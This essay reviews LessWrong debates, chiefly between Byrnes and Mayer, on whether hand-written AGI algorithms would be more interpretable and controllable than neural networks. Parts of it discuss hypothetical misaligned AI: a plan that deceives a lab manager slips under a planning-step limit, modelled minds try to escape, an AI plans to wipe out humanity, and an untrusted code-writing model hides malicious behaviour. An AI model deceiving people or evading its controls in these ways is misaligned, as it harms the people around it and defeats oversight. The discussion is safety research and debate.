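Byrnes referred Mayer to John Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). Wentworth's example is a small diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to read only because of its labels. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would not change the mathematics, and the same diagram could describe how exercise and room temperature affect someone's sleep. Wentworth argues that people are no better at checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees than at checking whether a neuron does.

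Mayer thought everything in Wentworth's post was true but its implied conclusion was "totally wrong". His counterexample was modular arithmetic, which people use with clocks: seven hours after nine o'clock is four o'clock. A neural network can learn to do this with Fourier transforms, which represent numbers using waves. Mayer said this method would be harder to understand than the obvious one even if somebody wrote it in Python.

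The obvious method is `(a + b) % 12`, which adds the hours and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12. A simple version of the wave method looks like this:

```
from math import cos, sin, pi

def add_hours(a, b):
    t = 2 * pi / 12
    x = cos(t*a)*cos(t*b) - sin(t*a)*sin(t*b)
    y = sin(t*a)*cos(t*b) + cos(t*a)*sin(t*b)
    return max(range(12), key=lambda c: x*cos(t*c) + y*sin(t*c))
```

The program treats each hour as an angle on the clock face. It calculates the cosine and sine of the combined angle, then scores each of the twelve hours by how closely it points in that direction. For 9 and 7, hour 4 scores 1 and its neighbours score about 0.87, so the program returns 4.

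Both programs give the same answers and use the same labels, `a` and `b`, but a reader can understand one at a glance and needs some trigonometry to understand the other. Mayer is therefore right that understanding a program depends on more than its labels. Byrnes objected that neither program has any unlabelled parameters, whereas an AGI would need them for any real task. He proposed a more realistic comparison between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one written in five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He thought the Python version was obviously less inscrutable, but not by much.

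At ten seconds a line, someone reading eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about seven years to read the Python version and about 139 years to read the weights at the same rate. The code is also easier to search, since a reader can look up every line that uses a certain variable and ignore the rest. But even after seven years of reading, they might not know which of the million names stands for a wheel.

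Mayer replied that it is easier to prove things about code, and that one could automatically rewrite a program into a clearer form that does the same thing. He also recalled image classifiers that worked less well than neural networks but were easier to interpret, and guessed that they were at most hundreds of lines long. Byrnes said this was certainly too short for human-level vision, because people recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object. He added that rewriting can't make a program simple if the visual world it has to capture is complex. He also said that proofs can't cover what an AGI will do in the real world, because no formal system describes that world. One can prove that quicksort puts numbers in order because "in order" has an exact definition, which "does not manipulate people" lacks.

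Byrnes and Mayer disagree partly about how many unlabelled parameters an AGI would have. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Byrnes wrote that a system with five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but that basically neither is interpretable when one has a trillion and the other a quadrillion. He expects any AGI to be near the large end. Mayer hopes to keep the unlabelled part in a form that people can still reason about. Neither had a working system to offer as evidence.

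### Limiting what the system can do

Mayer gave two examples of what people could do with a system they understood. If it plans by searching through a tree of possible actions, they could limit how many steps ahead it looks. He thought this would give them much better control than cutting a black box's computing power, because anyone who knows how tree search works knows what the limit means. They could also write a procedure that finds the smallest set of concepts the system needs for a task, and give it only those. For very many tasks, the AI would then be unable to think about manipulating people, even if its world model contained the knowledge.

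Byrnes was "100% confident" that people would have the option of making an AGI dumber. But nobody knows how many steps ahead an AI must plan before dangerous plans appear, or whether those plans take more steps than the ones people want. If an AI has to design a better solar cell, the intended plan might take eight steps, while a plan that starts by deceiving a laboratory manager into handing over more equipment might take five. A limit of six steps would then exclude the intended plan and allow the deceptive one.

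In Mayer's design, the limit's effect would also change as the system learned. The robot hand that fetches a sandwich needs ten plain moves, but only six steps once it has learned "grab" and "put down" as single actions. A limit of six steps would exclude the plan at first and allow it later, even if nobody had changed the code or the limit. Counting plain moves instead would work for a robot hand, but a single move such as sending an email can have consequences of any size.

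Byrnes objected to limiting an AI's concepts because people are part of the environment. An algorithm that can look at a street and learn that there are cars will also learn that there are humans, and one that can figure out an engine can figure out human psychology. This knowledge is useful even for designing solar cells, since an AI that can manipulate people can get the resources for more experiments. Developers could remove humans from the training data, which has its own problems, but they don't need a theory of intelligence to think of that.

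This objection does not quite apply to Mayer's proposal, which would keep only the knowledge a task requires. The objection shows that psychology would be useful for designing a solar cell, but one can probably be designed without it. Mayer's filter looks much less promising for uploading a human, his own example of a pivotal task, because a system that copies a mind needs to know a great deal about minds. He did not describe how the filter would work, and granted that it would not be perfect.

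Mayer also worried that a very accurate world model could contain minds. If the AI modelled a dangerous adversary in enough detail, the modelled adversary might try to escape from the AI. He hoped to constrain the algorithm to make such models impossible, or at least much less likely. Byrnes considered this risk exotic and easy to reduce. He was far more worried about an AI whose parts all work as designed but which plans to wipe out humanity because something in its world model has been wrongly marked as desirable.

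Another commenter made a better case for hand-written design, arguing that training tends to produce planning machinery that nobody can read and that is tied to one goal. If people instead designed machinery that works the same way for any goal, they could put in the goal they wanted. That would solve "inner alignment", the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its makers specified rather than one that arose during training. Someone replied that this would be an advance, but that the system might still apply its goal in unexpected ways in new situations or as it kept learning.

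Byrnes finally compared Mayer to someone who does not understand string theory but expects that understanding it would reveal a way to build a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can rule out such machines from general principles without knowing string theory, and Byrnes thought general principles also rule out an obvious way to guarantee that an AGI won't manipulate people. The comparison is too strong because conservation of energy is among the best-tested laws in physics, while Byrnes had a list of difficulties that nobody has yet overcome.

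### What to work on first

Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong commenter, said the project sounded worryingly like advancing capabilities now and figuring out alignment later. The alternative is to first work out what people want from an aligned system, then choose a world model. Steiner acknowledged that every big AI project also puts capabilities first, and that the alternative is murkier and has more philosophical problems.

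Mayer conceded that working out alignment in advance might be safer if the people building AI could coordinate, but he thought it was too slow because they can't. He claimed that understanding intelligence would make alignment much more tractable, especially for a single pivotal act, but not that it would solve alignment automatically. He said the project had already helped him, because a couple of approaches to alignment now seemed obvious that would not have before.

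Mayer used computer memory to explain why he doesn't start with a recognised alignment problem such as embedded agency, which is about how an agent can reason about a world it is part of. Modern computers use DRAM, a kind of memory that stores each bit as a small electric charge. Someone who wanted to understand computers could start with DRAM, but one can in principle build a computer without it, using only latches, simple circuits that hold a bit, for memory. Mayer would start with logic gates and the unit that does arithmetic. DRAM is much easier to understand after that, because it is obvious what memory has to do. Someone who began with DRAM might not know why storing a bit is important.

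The analogy explains his choice well, but it assumes that world models are like logic gates and embedded agency is like DRAM. One could argue for the opposite order, because a system inside the world can't store a complete copy of it. Mayer's question about what to keep in a limited memory is therefore partly a question about embedded agency.

Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations, doubted that anyone could solve alignment in advance. Ruthenis argued that keeping a generally intelligent system aligned as it learns requires knowing how it will change, which requires knowing what it is. Ruthenis compared this to defining a tetrahedron, which requires a geometry. Mayer replied that one can define tetrahedra in other geometries, and can study constraints without a full theory. For example, an agent might only modify itself in ways that it does not expect to reduce its utility later.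 Ruthenis answered that such constraints are exactly what a programmer would need to make an AI generally intelligent, so a robust alignment scheme would probably be easy to turn into a way to build AGI.

Mayer thought this might be true of a complete solution but not of every part. A theoretical solution to the stop button problem (how to build an AI that lets people switch it off) would be little help in building an AGI. Learning a world model of the video game Minecraft would help much more, and would probably also help with the stop button problem. Ruthenis agreed. The example supports Mayer's view that world models are a productive place to start, but it also supports Steiner's worry, because by Mayer's own account work on world models brings people closer to building AGI than work on the stop button problem does.

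### If the project succeeded

Byrnes distinguished between code being useful to researchers and being safe. He asked Mayer to imagine that somebody posted the source code of a misaligned superintelligence publicly on GitHub. Alignment researchers would learn a great deal from it, but it would also doom everyone.

He thought Mayer's approach, if it worked, would probably need orders of magnitude less computing power than language models. Many people could then run an AGI, which would make AGI much harder for governments to control. Such an AGI would also learn from less data, so the world might have less time with clumsy, mediocre AGIs before much more capable ones arrived. Language models rely heavily on human concepts and reason partly in words that people can read, which might help with safety.

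Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) gives numbers for the general case, without discussing Mayer. He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could train a new, brain-like kind of human-level AI and run it at human speed. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could probably train a superintelligence. Only about 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate a system that seems irrelevant from a superintelligence. His main evidence is the human brain, which grows from a fairly small genome and can learn anything from farming to rocketry. The brain shows that such an algorithm exists, but gives little indication of how soon people will find it or whether Mayer's work leads there.

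Byrnes had also told Mayer that language models might plateau anyway, in which case it would not matter that Mayer's system was easier to understand than they are. The models have kept improving so far. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that they will never scale to superintelligence, though he admits that he could be wrong.

The LessWrong discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* explains why readability and capability might rise together. Forcing a network into a form that suits people but does not fit the world damages its performance. One participant estimated that useful levels of sparsity (keeping most connections at zero) make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. A structure that did fit the world would make a system both easier to read and more capable, so everyone would adopt it, possibly before anyone understood it well enough to make it safe. Another participant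 thought the estimate was pessimistic, and doubted that understanding a model deeply would improve efficiency much, because understanding a model and making it efficient need different kinds of knowledge.

Mayer "totally" agreed with Byrnes that cheap AGI would be dangerous and concluded that one must try very hard not to leak working code. He told Steiner that anyone who found the algorithm before knowing how to steer it should ideally not even run it.

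He had already faced this problem when he looked for funding after the 2024 camp. In *fund me please i work so hard that my feet start bleeding* (Mayer, 2024), he imagines a video of an algorithm that, without neural networks, learns Minecraft from scratch in a couple of days and then finds a diamond in less than an hour. Anyone could see that this was impressive. Mayer said that he did not have such an algorithm, would not make it public if he did, and was unsure at what point a result becomes too dangerous to publish. He could offer documents and digital whiteboards from the camp, but no polished results. One problem he had worked on there was how to use binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possibilities, to approximate a hull around a set of points.

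His caution makes his output hard to judge. A researcher who has found nothing and one who is hiding something important may publish equally little, so the short public record is only weak evidence that the work failed, and no evidence that it succeeded. One commenter on the funding post argued that ideas that are unsafe to publish also have to be valuable on their own, because they can't contribute to the field piece by piece. This makes such research riskier for funders, who also can't supervise a lone researcher the way an organisation can.

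### Two related proposals

In 2024, two researchers at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, proposed that language models should write AI systems in plain code. A model would suggest one change at a time, and people and other programs would review and test each change before accepting it. Machines would do most of the writing, and the result would be a collection of narrow systems rather than the one general algorithm Mayer wants.

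They tried this on a small image-recognition task, distinguishing pictures of one class of flower from other pictures. They trained small networks to recognise petals and the discs at the centre of flowers, then combined these into a detector for flower heads. The full system was right less than 80% of the time, compared with 92% for an ordinary small network and 50% for guessing. Its labels were meaningful because people had sorted the pieces of the pictures by hand, after language models proved too unreliable. But this brings back the first half of Byrnes's dilemma, because somebody would have to supervise the parts of every kind of object in the world.

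A commenter mentioned a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in C code that looks innocent. If the model that writes the code can't be trusted, reviewers have to catch nearly every bug. Mayer avoids this problem by having people write the algorithm. The two researchers also acknowledged that leaked code would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that success could speed up AI progress.

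*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (Ruthenis, 2025) is a proposal closer to Mayer's. It aims for a powerful world model with no agent attached, which people could read and use to find, for example, a way to upload minds. A program would compress a large body of data into the shortest description in a language people understand, such as Python. Ruthenis expects this to produce a hierarchy in which each definition is simple once one knows the earlier ones. Reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and new physics at the same time.

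This directly answers Byrnes's dilemma, since the system would learn its own facts and people could still work out what the entries mean. One commenter objected that powerful predictors have to be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in one's head, yet people can find and understand the part they need. Whether compression would produce such a hierarchy is less clear. The shortest description may instead have no separate parts, which is why the second method in the modular induction post failed.

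Other commenters raised the same problems Mayer had faced. One argued that an accurate model of the world must include the agents in it, which might try to break out. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, since a model of biology or physics might be enough. Another feared someone would attach the world model to an agent. Ruthenis agreed that powerful compression algorithms should not be openly published, and proposed sharing them only with people who understand the risk and can keep a secret. The commenter replied that people in AI are notoriously bad at this.

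Byrnes doubted that a system could build a good world model without wanting anything. There is endless detail to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts, and the system would need aims to decide what was worth studying. He found it ironic that he was always begging people not to reverse-engineer the part of the brain that does this kind of learning, while Ruthenis's work might lead somewhere similar. But he said he would be "grudgingly OK" with such work if the person doing it kept the results extremely secret unless they had a great theory of how sharing them would help, and had good judgement about whether they had one.
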